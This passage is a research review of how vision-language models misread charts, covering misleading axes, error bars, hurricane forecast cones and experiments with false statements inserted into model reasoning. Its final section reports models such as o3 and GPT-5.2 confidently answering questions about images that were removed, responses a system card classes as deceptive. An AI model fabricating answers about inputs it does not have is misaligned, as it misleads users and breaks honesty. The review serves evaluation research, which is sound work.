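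*Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compared eight older models with people on 851 questions from six graph tests. Across questions, it correlated the share of people who answered correctly with the share of a model's ten attempts that were correct. Two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.89 to 1.00, depending on the test. GPT-4V, the model closest to people, reached 0.21 to 0.55 when unusable answers counted as wrong. Squaring GPT-4V's correlations shows that a question's difficulty for people accounts for about 4% to 30% of the variation in the model's accuracy.

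GPT-4V's performance was closer to people's when compared by broad type of task, such as finding a value or doing arithmetic. The two tended to do well or badly on the same types (a correlation of 0.94, from only six data points). But GPT-4V did better than people on some types of chart, including pie charts with numerical answers, and much worse on stacked bars.

Newer models also have different strengths and weaknesses from people. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), models retrieved values correctly 76% of the time on one of the same tests, compared with 56% for people. When told to answer like someone with low graph literacy, the models scored 93%. Models are therefore unlikely to be good at predicting which figures readers will find hard.

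GPT-4V dates from 2023, and Verma and colleagues say it is still unclear whether systems such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 read charts in human-like ways. Until someone tests this, checking a random sample of figures is safer than checking only those that look hard to read.

### Why longer reasoning can preserve a wrong first reading

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next piece. Once it has written that a bar stands at 40, it can easily reuse that number, but to check it, the model has to extract the value from the image again.

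*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) tested whether models recover from a false statement inserted at the start of their reasoning. The study used ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and gave each model only questions it could answer correctly without the false statement. On charts, the models recovered and answered correctly 69.1% of the time on average, and gave the answer implied by the false value 19.8% of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same place, accuracy was 96.0%. When the models had the chart's data as a text table instead of an image, recovery rose by about nine percentage points.

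The models that accepted a false statement still attended to the image but almost never disputed the statement. Phrasing the statement as the model's own observation made the model less likely to recover from the error. Telling models to check made them reject true statements as well as false ones.

Real misreadings may be harder to correct than these inserted ones. The false statements contradicted values printed on the charts, but an unlabeled curve has no printed values to check against. A model that made the mistake itself may also repeat it when it looks again. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model that misperceived an image, re-examined it and kept the error.

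A sentence such as "let me check the figure again" is weak evidence that a model has checked anything. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about an image, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer and added a sentence like this. Most of the images were mathematical or technical, and only some were charts. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 34.1% correctly, compared with 88.8% when it saw only the new image. When the request to look again came as a separate message from the user, it scored 85.4%. The version of Qwen3-VL-32B trained for long reasoning lost 48.3 percentage points after the swap, while the ordinary version lost 17.9.

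Extra reasoning can also turn a correct reading into a wrong one. On ChartQA, a common chart benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.7% when it answered directly and 75.1% in its thinking mode.

Models sometimes correct an early mistake. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), these corrections often came from general knowledge, such as the fact that kites usually fly high, rather than from the image. With a chart, relying on general knowledge would pull the answer toward the expected value, which is a problem when the data are surprising.

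### How far the findings apply to the strongest models

None of the studies of model internals above covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, and there are signs that some of the weaknesses do not carry over to these models.

On FUGU's position questions, which use simple plots, the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% and 99.6%. GPT-5 got only 19.7% of the averages right, possibly because the test cut answers off at 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Models also differ in how often they recover from a false first reading. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the open model Gemma-4-26B recovered on 98.5% of the chart questions, while ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on 38.7%.

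Leading models still misread gridlines on the harder charts in Chartography, but outsiders can't tell whether the errors arise in the encoder or in the transfer from the encoder to the language model. When a model measures a bar with code, it receives the height as text, so the transfer no longer has to preserve the bar's exact position. The model still has to find the right bar and axis.

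## Experiments with misleading axes and scales

Suppose a bar chart compares values of 50 and 52 on an axis that starts at 48. The bars are 2 and 4 units tall, so a difference of 4% looks like a doubling. If an axis starts at s, the bar for b is (b − s)/(a − s) times as tall as the bar for a. Here that ratio is 1.04 when s is 0, 1.2 when s is 40 and 2 when s is 48. A model that reads each bar against the ticks still gets 50 and 52, but one that compares the heights may report that the quantity doubled. Someone who sees only the summary can't detect the error.

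Changing where an axis starts does not change the data, so researchers can isolate the effect of a misleading axis by asking a model the same question about two versions of a chart, one with that axis and one without.

### Common faults and their honest uses

Truncated axes are one of several designs that these experiments test. Most of them also have legitimate uses.

| Design | False impression | Honest use |
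| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated axis | A small difference looks large | Line charts of quantities with a narrow range, such as body temperature |
| Inverted axis | A rise looks like a fall | Ocean depth, or star brightness, where lower magnitudes mean brighter stars |
| Dual axis | Two unrelated series seem to move together | Temperature and rainfall on one climate chart |
| Uneven intervals | A steady change seems to speed up or slow down | Logarithmic scales |
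| 3D effects | Nearer elements look larger | Surface plots of a quantity that depends on two variables |

The first four are routine in scientific figures, while a 3D pie chart has no comparable justification. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) lists four reasons chart authors may mislead by accident: unfamiliarity with good practice, a preference for attractive charts, lack of space, and forgotten labels or context. None of the studies below measures how often these designs appear in scientific papers or policy reports.

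### Original and manipulated versions of the same chart

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, drew 800 charts from real data tables and made a manipulated version of each. There were 100 pairs for each of eight faults. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the same question about both versions on a seven-point scale. For a truncated bar chart, the question was how much two bars differed. The prompt gave no hint that a chart might be misleading.

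Across more than 16,000 responses, inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretching or squashing a line chart changed the answers of nine models, and truncated axes changed the answers of seven, including all five commercial models. Only three of the eight faults significantly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A significant change shows that the drawing mattered, but not that the answers got worse. A model might have been wrong about the original chart and right about the manipulated one. The test can also miss real harm, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore measured how much error the fault added. Their score is the average over all pairs of

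|M − G| − |O − G|,

where G is the correct option, O is the model's answer for the original chart and M is its answer for the manipulated one. If the correct option is 3 and the model answers 4 and then 6, the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2.

Inverted axes added at least about 2 points of error for eight of the ten models in this second study, including 1.97 for GPT-4o and 2.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For comparison, mistaking a moderate increase for a moderate decrease counts as a 4-point error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error grew by only 0.18. Truncated axes added much less error, at most 0.66 points for any model. This makes sense, since truncation exaggerates a difference while inversion reverses it.

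Some of the 2025 results did not hold up in the second study, which used an expanded set of charts and mostly different models. Changing a chart's proportions significantly affected one model instead of nine, and truncation no longer measurably affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results for a single model and fault therefore seem to depend a good deal on the details of the study. The harm from inverted axes is the most secure finding.

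### Accuracy on misleading charts

*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts, which covered 17 kinds of fault, and 124 questions about ordinary charts. All the questions had known answers. Average accuracy was about 50% on the ordinary charts and 26.4% on the misleading ones, where random guessing would score 25.6%.

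People also do worse on misleading charts. On two tests that supplied many of these questions, human accuracy was 80% and 89% on ordinary charts but 39% and 49% on misleading ones. People's accuracy fell by more percentage points than the models' did, but it was much higher on ordinary charts and still higher on misleading ones.

Newer models do better on both kinds of chart, but the gap remains. GPT-5 correctly answered 89.5% of the questions about ordinary charts and 55.9% of those about misleading charts. Part of the gap could come from harder questions, because most of the misleading charts in the test have no ordinary counterpart. But on the 56 that have a counterpart with the same data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy still fell from 62.5% with the ordinary charts to 37.5% with the misleading ones.

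Models' general knowledge also raised some scores. Tonglet and colleagues picked 22 questions about real events that could be answered from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. Such knowledge does not help a model read a figure that reports new data.

In *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) built Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark of 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 kinds of fault in ten types of chart. One wrong option in each question is the answer that the chart's false impression suggests, so a model can score near chance without guessing. They tested 16 models on a sample of 605 questions, and the best, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 48.0%.

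GPT-4o answered 34.9% of the questions correctly, chose the trap 38.4% of the time and another wrong option 26.7% of the time. The trap therefore accounts for 59% of its errors, compared with about a third for a model guessing at random.

Inverted axes and other reversed scales misled the models most often. Averaged across all models, 66.9% of answers to these questions were the wrong answer suggested by the drawing, and 24.5% were correct. The suggested answer therefore accounted for almost nine in ten errors. For badly chosen axis ranges, a category that includes truncated axes, 33.3% of answers were the one the drawing suggested and 37.7% were wrong in some other way. Many of these other errors may have been ordinary misreadings.

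### Six corrections and what they cost

Tonglet and colleagues also tested six ways to correct a model's answers without retraining it:

1. Warn the model, with a definition of the exact fault in the chart.
2. Have the model write out the axis labels and ticks, then add them to the question.
3. Have the model extract the data table, then add it to the question.
4. Add both the axes and the table.
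5. Give only the extracted table to a text-only model, which never sees the chart.
6. Have a text-only model write code that redraws the chart from the extracted table with standard settings, then ask about the new chart.

They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The percentages below are averages of the three models' scores.

| Correction | Misleading charts | Ordinary charts |
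| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6% | 54.1% |
| Warning | 25.7% | 54.6% |
| Axes added | 24.5% | 52.2% |
| Table added | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Axes and table added | 25.7% | 50.5% |
| Table only | 42.0% | 47.0% |
| Redrawn chart | 32.4% | 50.5% |

Only the last two methods produced significant gains, and redrawing the chart did so for just two of the three models. Both methods remove the misleading chart from the prompt. When the original chart was included, the models relied on it even if they also had the table.

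Using the table alone lowered accuracy on ordinary charts by 7 points, because the extraction step introduced wrong values or lost information. At these averages, the method raises overall accuracy only if more than about 28% of the charts are misleading (0.28 × 18.4 points gained roughly equals 0.72 × 7.0 points lost). Few offices are likely to see that many misleading charts. Redrawing lowered accuracy on ordinary charts by less, and the drop was not statistically significant.

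The method also depends on extracting the table correctly. InternVL2.5-8B extracted a correct table from 81% of the charts with truncated axes and 50% of those with uneven intervals, but from only 15% of those with inverted axes, 8% of those with 3D effects and none of those with dual axes. The method is therefore unreliable for inverted axes, which do the most harm.

These corrections do not seem to help stronger models. When GPT-5-mini extracted the tables and a small text-only model answered from them, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on ordinary ones. Tonglet and colleagues attribute the drop to the small model's weaker reasoning. Redrawing the charts made little difference to GPT-5-mini.

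Keeping the chart and inspecting it more closely has worked better. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that first checks enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes for known faults, without using the question. Another step extracts the printed text and numbers, and a final step reconciles the two sets of findings. On 305 Misleading ChartQA questions, the procedure raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 70.5% to 81.3% and cut its trap answers from 19.3% to 9.5%. It also scored 94.3% on a set of ordinary charts, but Zhang and colleagues compared that score with a different model's, so it does not show whether the extra steps reduce accuracy on ordinary charts.

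### Noticing a fault and still getting it wrong

A model may describe a rise as a fall because it failed to detect an inverted axis, or it may detect the inversion and still describe a fall. Closer inspection of the figure can fix only the first failure.

The models in *The Perils of Chart Deception* had to justify their answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the inversion for 79 of the 100 charts with inverted axes. The open models never mentioned it, so they probably hadn't noticed it.

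Tonglet and colleagues, by contrast, warned the models of the exact problem, but the warning raised accuracy by at most 4.9 points. Chen and colleagues had models mark the misleading part of a chart before answering. The models marked the wrong area in more than half of the cases the researchers inspected. Even when they marked and explained the right area, a third of their answers were wrong.

Mahbub and colleagues (2026) had models write a structured description of each chart, then answer using both the description and the image. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both recorded that the axis was inverted, but only Pro then reported the correct trend. Flash reported the trend the line appeared to show. Across the benchmark, the procedure reduced the extra error caused by chart faults from 0.099 to 0.024 points for Pro but increased it from 0.109 to 0.135 for Flash.

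If a summary mentions that an axis is inverted but gets the trend wrong, readers still have a reason to look at the figure. They lose that reason if a later summary leaves out the inverted axis, and such details tend to be left out.

Models asked to look for faults also find them in sound charts. For *When Visuals Aren’t the Problem*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues collected 1,110 pairs of charts and captions where only the chart is misleading, 793 where only the caption is, 501 where both are and 611 where neither is. Models had to choose which errors applied from a list of seven chart errors and seven caption errors, such as cherry-picking or inferring a cause from a correlation. The F1 score combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1.

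Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69 when only the chart was misleading and 0.50 when only the caption was. GPT-5 scored 0.67 and 0.53, respectively. Both scored 0.89 at recognizing dual axes, but on inverted axes Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.49 and GPT-5 scored 0.15.

Both models had their lowest F1 score, 0.04, on captions that misstate what the chart shows. An AI summary makes the same error when it misreads a figure. The models' flags for this error were close to useless, though they did not necessarily miss 96% of these captions, since F1 also falls when a model flags an error too often.

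The models also raised many false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported only 46.6% of the sound pairs as free of errors, and GPT-5 only 29.6%. The prompt's list of possible errors may have encouraged this. Blasilli and Angelini saw a related problem when they showed 16 models charts from tweets about COVID-19 without saying which were misleading. The models gave much the same explanations of why a chart might mislead for sound charts as for misleading ones.

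### The newest models tested

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which are the most recent in any of these experiments. The models acted as agents that read a chart on a web page, chose an action in a form and submitted it. Each of the 140 tasks had a version with a misleading chart and one with a corrected chart.

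Average success fell from 77.4% with the corrected charts to 43.2% with the misleading ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 83.6% to 51.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 85.0% to 54.3%. Only 62 of the 140 pairs involve axes or scales. Many of the others involve misleading annotations or selective data, so the drop does not measure the effect of axis faults alone.

The errors again matched the false impression the charts gave. In 689 cases an agent succeeded with the corrected chart but failed with the misleading one, and in 616 of these (89%) it took the action that the false impression suggested. A general warning to check the axes, labels and values raised six models' average success on misleading charts only from 40.8% to 45.6%.

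Agents did sometimes recover. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the largest source of a city's water supply. It first chose groundwater, which had the tallest bar, then listed the printed values (29.8% for groundwater and 41.2% for surface water) and changed its answer.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The agents that Li and colleagues tested could not enlarge the chart or run code on it, and tools for doing so greatly improved scores on Chartography. Code that measures a bar against the axis ticks would give the right value even if the axis were truncated, but this only helps if the model takes the measurement.

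### From multiple-choice answers to summaries

None of the experiments with paired charts tested summaries, so their error rates may overestimate or underestimate the errors in summaries. The rates may be too high because a multiple-choice question directs the model to the distorted feature, which a summary might never mention, and a trap option supplies the false conclusion. But a model writing a summary also has to decide what is important, and a truncated axis could lead it to open with a trivial difference. A multiple-choice test would not detect that error of emphasis.

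The results for inverted axes are likely to carry over to summaries better than those for truncated axes. A model that chooses "moderate decrease" when shown an inverted axis would probably also write that sales fell. With a truncated axis, a model might rate the difference as large but still write "sales rose from 50 to 52", which is accurate. Giving the values therefore limits the harm, whereas "sales rose sharply" would repeat the exaggeration.

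A summary can also include a caveat, unlike a multiple-choice answer. A direct test would have models summarize both versions of each chart. People who saw only the summaries would then judge the direction and size of the change, and researchers could compare those judgments with the data.

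## Error bars, confidence intervals and forecast ranges

There is no single convention for what error bars represent, so they can mislead readers without breaking one, unlike truncated or inverted axes. Suppose a chart compares two groups with means of 10 and 14, and an error bar extends 2.55 units above and below each mean. The bars overlap, since one runs from 7.45 to 12.55 and the other from 11.45 to 16.55. Whether the chart is good evidence of a real difference depends on what the bars represent, but the chart looks the same whatever they represent.

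### One pair of bars, several conclusions

If the bars are 95% confidence intervals from large, independent samples, each arm is 1.96 standard errors long, so the standard error of each mean is 2.55/1.96 = 1.30. The standard error of the difference is √(1.30² + 1.30²) = 1.84, so the observed difference of 4 is 2.17 standard errors from zero. The p-value is about 0.03, meaning that if the true means were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

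If the bars are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(2.55² + 2.55²) = 3.61. The difference is only 1.11 standard errors from zero, and p is about 0.27. If the bars are standard deviations, p also depends on the sample size, which authors often give only in the caption or the text.

| What the bars show | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% confidence intervals | 0.03 | 0.4 to 7.6 |
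| Standard errors | 0.27 | −3.1 to 11.1 |
| Standard deviations, 3 per group | 0.13 | −1.8 to 9.8 |
| Standard deviations, 25 per group | below 0.0001 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

Many readers judge such charts by whether the bars overlap, but this rule fails in opposite directions for the two most similar conventions, 95% confidence intervals and standard errors. If two bars have arms of equal length h, they stop overlapping when the means are 2h apart. With 95% intervals, the difference is already significant at 1.41h, so the bars can overlap even when the result is significant. With standard errors, it becomes significant only at 2.77h, so there can be a gap between the bars even when the evidence is weak. When the bars just touch, the p-value is 0.006 for 95% intervals and 0.16 for standard errors.

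The calculation also assumes that the groups are independent. In *PlotPick*, Carstensen (2026) had several models extract numbers from the same 300 charts. GPT-5.4 mini scored 93.4% (interval 91.8 to 94.9) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.2% (90.8 to 93.6). The intervals mostly overlap, but Carstensen could compare the two models chart by chart, and the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 2.25 points, just excludes zero. Treating the scores as independent would have given an interval of roughly −1 to 3 points, which includes zero. Readers could not calculate the narrower interval from the error bars alone.

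Readers need the caption as well as the drawing to interpret error bars. Under the conference checklist in the *ChartMuseum* paper, authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, but not every chart includes this information. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that an AI lab that plots one standard error instead of a 95% interval makes the uncertainty look about half as large. If an official pastes in such a chart without its caption, the model can't determine which convention applies, and its summary should state that.

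### How well people read intervals

Models don't have to be very good at interpreting confidence intervals to match people. Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) told 562 Dutch students and researchers that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, then asked them to judge six statements about it, all of which were false. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, only about 2% of participants rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.04). *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* notes that participants accepted three statements on average.

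The survey may exaggerate the problem. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that its design could have produced the result, and that some of the statements are defensible under a second interpretation of confidence intervals. When they repeated the survey with two correct statements added, about 50% to 80% of their first-year students still accepted each of the original false ones. These rates are probably a better guide than the 2%, which excludes any participant who misjudged a single debatable statement.

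Those participants read about an interval in words. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, biology undergraduates explained drawn error bars, and 27% mentioned standard deviations, 6% standard errors and 2% confidence intervals. Another 8% thought the bars showed outliers. One student rightly objected that the chart had no label for what its error bars represented, but then assumed that the true density of lobsters lay inside them, which would be wrong about a third of the time if the bars showed standard errors.

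Even highly trained scientists can misinterpret error bars, according to a 2005 study by Belia and colleagues that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite in *VIZTA*. The writing about charts that models are trained on presumably contains many of these mistakes.

### Forecast ranges and climate scenarios

People also mistake a drawn range of uncertainty in a forecast for a definite quantity, which the psychologists Joslyn and Savelli call the deterministic construal error. For example, someone may think a bracket around tomorrow's forecast high runs from the night's low to the day's high.

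Hurricane maps cause similar confusion. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's predicted path, which widens because the storm's position is harder to predict further ahead. *Do Large Language Models Reason About Uncertainty Like Humans?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies which found that people often think a wider cone means a stronger storm, assume that places outside the cone are safe, or put too much trust in the line down the middle.

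A shaded band can also show either the uncertainty in an average or the likely range for an individual result. In the earlier blood sugar example, a 95% band for the next person tested would be about six times as wide as the band for the average. Someone who mistakes the narrower band for the wider one will be far too confident about individual outcomes.

In its 2021 summary for policymakers, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) plotted future warming as five lines, one for each emissions scenario, and shaded a range around only two of them. The gaps between the lines depend on how much people emit, while the shading shows how uncertain the warming is for a given scenario. A summary that gives one range from the lowest line to the highest confuses the two. A summary could also present the three unshaded projections as exact, although they are uncertain too.

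*A Constructive Scientific Methodology to Improve Climate Figures from IPCC* (2025) proposes a way to improve such figures. None of the human studies above tested officials on an IPCC graph, so they give only indirect evidence of how policy audiences read these graphs. Other designs may help. According to the review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), error bars can put too much emphasis on the range inside the bar. People estimated probabilities more accurately from quantile dot plots, where each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, than from smooth density curves.

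### GPT-4o and the hurricane cone

Liu and colleagues ran what appears to be the only published test of how a vision-language model interprets a drawn forecast range. They showed GPT-4o, a model from 2024, images that each contained a 72-hour forecast for a real hurricane and the location of an oil platform. GPT-4o answered directly from the images, rating the damage the platform would suffer at 24 or 48 hours on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main phase, the researchers used six storms and drew each forecast in five ways, including a cone with a center line, a cone alone and an ensemble (a bundle of possible tracks). They compared the model's ratings with those of 200 people from an earlier study.

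For most formats, GPT-4o accepted the accurate statements in a questionnaire about what the images meant and rejected the misleading ones, including some that people often accept. Yet its damage ratings did not follow from those answers. When it saw a cone, it rated damage to a platform at the predicted center of the storm about 0.6 points higher at 48 hours than at 24 hours, but when it saw the ensemble, its rating was 1.3 points lower at 48 hours.

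The storms were the same, so the format must have caused the difference. The falling ratings make more sense, because a storm with a less certain path is less likely to hit any particular point. GPT-4o could therefore explain in words that a wide cone means uncertainty and still treat it as a sign of danger. The questionnaire may also overstate the model's understanding, since the prompt had already explained each type of image.

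Briefly clarifying in the prompt that uncertainty is different from storm strength partly corrected the model's ratings. Keeping earlier trials in the conversation reduced the rise for the plain cone by about 0.5 points, but it also increased the model's average stated confidence from about 5 to about 6 out of 7.

In the cone images with a center line, people's 24-hour ratings fell by 0.121 points for each unit of distance from the center, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.045. Liu and colleagues interpret this as less of the human bias toward the center. It could also mean that GPT-4o gave too little weight to the platform's location, since risk does fall with distance from the likely path. There are no correct ratings to show which explanation is right. The model also sometimes justified its ratings by whether the platform was inside the cone, even when the image showed only a center line.

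The study includes 117,600 question-and-answer pairs, so its averages are precise, but all the model responses come from GPT-4o and cover only a handful of storms. Liu and colleagues tried six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and chose GPT-4o because it was the only one whose ratings varied with time, location and format. Other models of that generation might have done worse. The results provide little evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and they do not give a rate of misreading for any model.

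### Box plots, survival curves and climate claims

No comparable test seems to exist for error bars, confidence bands or the fan charts that central banks use for inflation forecasts, though several studies come close.

Box plots show spread directly, with a box from the lower to the upper quartile and lines extending toward the extremes. In runs from April to October 2026, Carstensen asked nine models to turn 50 synthetic box plots into tables. Their F1 scores, which fall when a model misses numbers or gets them wrong, ranged from 64.2% to 97.3%. The best models can evidently recover the ends of a drawn range from a clean chart. But the scoring ignored labels, so a model that swapped the minimum and the lower quartile would get the same score.

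DePlot, an older system built only to convert charts into tables, scored 24.8%. It returned one value for each box and left out the spread. *PlotPick* prompts its model for the size and type of every error bar, but Carstensen did not test how accurately the model fills in those fields.

Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026), in *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, generated scientific figures with randomly chosen error bars and recorded the data behind them. They then collected 33,560 answers about 200 figures from versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. This gave them most of what they would need to test directly how well the models read error bars, but their results cover the number of panels, the text of labels, averages and similar features, not the error bars.

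Work on reading survival plots has concentrated on the curves rather than the confidence bands around them. *KM-GPT* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs patient-level data from these plots. The system read the axes, the number of curves and the number of patients at risk with 100% accuracy, and its developers checked the reconstructed curves by laying them over the originals and comparing median survival times. *KMGen* (2026) instructs a model to write code that traces each curve, checks that it starts near 100% survival and removes any upward steps. Neither evaluation shows whether a model can read a confidence band. Still, a researcher could calculate a confidence interval from reconstructed patient data, even if the original figure had none.

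In *ClimateViz* (2025), models did worse than people at checking claims against climate charts, especially when the claim required statistical interpretation. This is consistent with models reading uncertainty poorly, but statistical interpretation covers much more than intervals.

### Intervals in the main benchmarks

High scores on the main benchmarks don't show that a model can read intervals. CharXiv builds its descriptive questions from 19 templates about titles, labels, ticks, legends, trends and layout, and none covers intervals. Its free-form reasoning questions could include some about intervals, but CharXiv groups them by answer type, so its scores don't show how models do on intervals. The results usually reported for ChartMuseum and Chartography don't separate out interval questions either.

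The usual scoring rule would also be too loose, because its 5% tolerance applies to the value at the end of the bar and not to the length of the arm, the distance from the mean to that end. In the example with two means, the upper end of the first bar is at 12.55, and the rule would accept a reading of 13.17. That reading makes the arm 3.17 units long instead of 2.55, an error of 24%. If both bars were 95% intervals and a model overestimated both arms by this much, the p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.08, and the difference would no longer look significant. For data extraction, the same error would change a study's weight in a pooled estimate.

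### Misread or left out

A model can misread an interval, or read it correctly but leave it out of the summary. The sentences below are all possible summaries of the chart with means of 10 and 14, assuming its bars are 95% confidence intervals.

| Failure | Sentence in the summary | How a reader might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong length | "The second mean was 14 (95% interval 12.5 to 15.5)" | Only by measuring the bar |
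| Wrong type | "Most people in the second group scored between 11.45 and 16.55" | By checking the caption |
| Wrong inference | "The intervals overlap, so the groups do not differ" | From the sentence, with some knowledge of statistics |
| Omission | "The second group scored 14, compared with 10 in the first" | By asking whether the figure had an interval |

Each failure needs its own remedy. Code that measures an error bar can correct a misread length but can't supply a missing caption or make a model mention the interval. A template that requires an interval beside every estimate would prevent most omissions, though it might encourage a model to invent intervals that the figure does not show. The first three failures occur only when the text or figure gives some sign of the interval, whereas an omission leaves a sentence that is true and looks complete. Relay experiments and comparisons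 of summaries with papers suggest that models often drop qualifications from prose, but those studies do not measure how often a model drops an interval it has read from a figure.

Uncertainty can also disappear when a system turns text into a chart. Zhang, Aurelia and Tang (2026), in *UncertaintyVis*, give the example of a research center of "nearly 70,000 square meters", which a conventional system draws as a bar at exactly 70,000. They collected 211 expressions of uncertainty from 12 documents and built a system that marks them in its charts. For example, an approximate value gets a tilde and a bar with a wavy top.

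Twelve people tested the result, matching charts to the right text 85% of the time and text to the right chart 76% of the time. The markings worked consistently on bar and pie charts but need a redesign on line charts. The test is small, but it is encouraging evidence that a chart can preserve a hedge. Zhang and colleagues give examples of existing systems losing hedges but don't measure how often this happens, and they study words such as "nearly", not statistical intervals. If an office turns a model's summary back into a chart for a briefing, though, both conversions would have to preserve the interval.

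### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would be cheap to run. Researchers could draw 400 charts of group means with error bars and give every chart four captions. Three would identify the bars as standard deviations, standard errors or 95% intervals and state the sample size, and the fourth would leave the type out. In separate conversations, a model would then do four things:

1. Give the two ends of each bar.
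2. Identify what the bars represent.
3. Judge whether the data show a difference between the groups.
4. Summarize the chart in two sentences for an official.

The first two tasks would measure misreading. If a model gets both right but leaves the interval out of its summary, the failure is an omission. If no caption identifies the bars, the correct answer to the second task is that what they represent cannot be determined from the chart. With 400 charts per caption type, an error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

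The drawing stays the same under all four captions, so a model that always gives the same answer to the third task is ignoring the caption. Running the test with and without image and code tools would show how many of the errors come from measuring the bars. The researchers could add fan charts and climate scenarios, and ask the model how likely the real outcome is to fall outside the shaded range. They could then give officials only the summaries and ask them for the same probability, which would show how much of the uncertainty reaches decision makers.

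## Experiments that remove the evidence or contradict what the model expects

An office that has a model read hundreds of figures can tolerate small errors that are as often too high as too low, because they mostly cancel out. Errors that lean toward what everyone already believes are a bigger problem, because they skew the overall picture toward that belief and readers are less likely to question them.

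### Signed error

Suppose officials expect unemployment to have been about 5%, and a chart shows that it was 8%. Readings of 7% and 9% are equally wrong, but only the first leans toward the expectation. The signed error captures the difference:

s × (r − v),

where r is the reading, v is the true value, and s is +1 if the expected value is above v and −1 if it is below. Here s is −1, so a reading of 7% has a signed error of +1 point and a reading of 9% has one of −1.

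If a model makes ten errors of size 5, five toward the expected side and five away from it, the average signed error is zero. If eight are toward it and two away, the average is (8 × 5 − 2 × 5)/10 = +3. The mean absolute error is 5 in both cases. Ten errors are too few to prove a lean, because at least eight would fall on the expected side 5.5% of the time even if each were equally likely to fall on either side. If 80 out of 100 errors fell on the expected side, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

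The calculation needs an expected value, or at least an expected side, and a model can get one from several places.

| Cause | Example | What an experiment should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior knowledge | The model has learned that a country's emissions are rising, and reports a rise when the chart shows a fall | The data, but not the question or the design |
| Captions | The caption gives a wrong number, and the model repeats it | The caption, but not the figure |
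| User pressure | An official asks for evidence that a program worked | The user's stated preference, and nothing else |
| Pressure to answer | A label is illegible, but the form requires an entry | Whether the figure is readable, or whether the model may decline |

Pressure to answer makes a model give a value when it should abstain, but it doesn't push the model toward any particular value. The value has to come from another source, such as prior knowledge or the caption.

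### Questions about images that are not there

The simplest test of pressure to answer is to remove the figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a version of CharXiv with all images removed, so the right response is to point out that the chart is missing. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the nonexistent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

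Some of that improvement probably came from training on similar tasks. OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, including images they asked about, and rewarded GPT-5 for responding that it could not complete the task.

The improvement did not carry over to the next models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives a rate of about 34% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the requirements were lenient. The later test counts any attempt at an answer, while the earlier one counted responses that a classifier labeled deceptive, so the rise from 9% to 34% may partly reflect a change in scoring. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is less likely to have that explanation because both models were measured on the same test.

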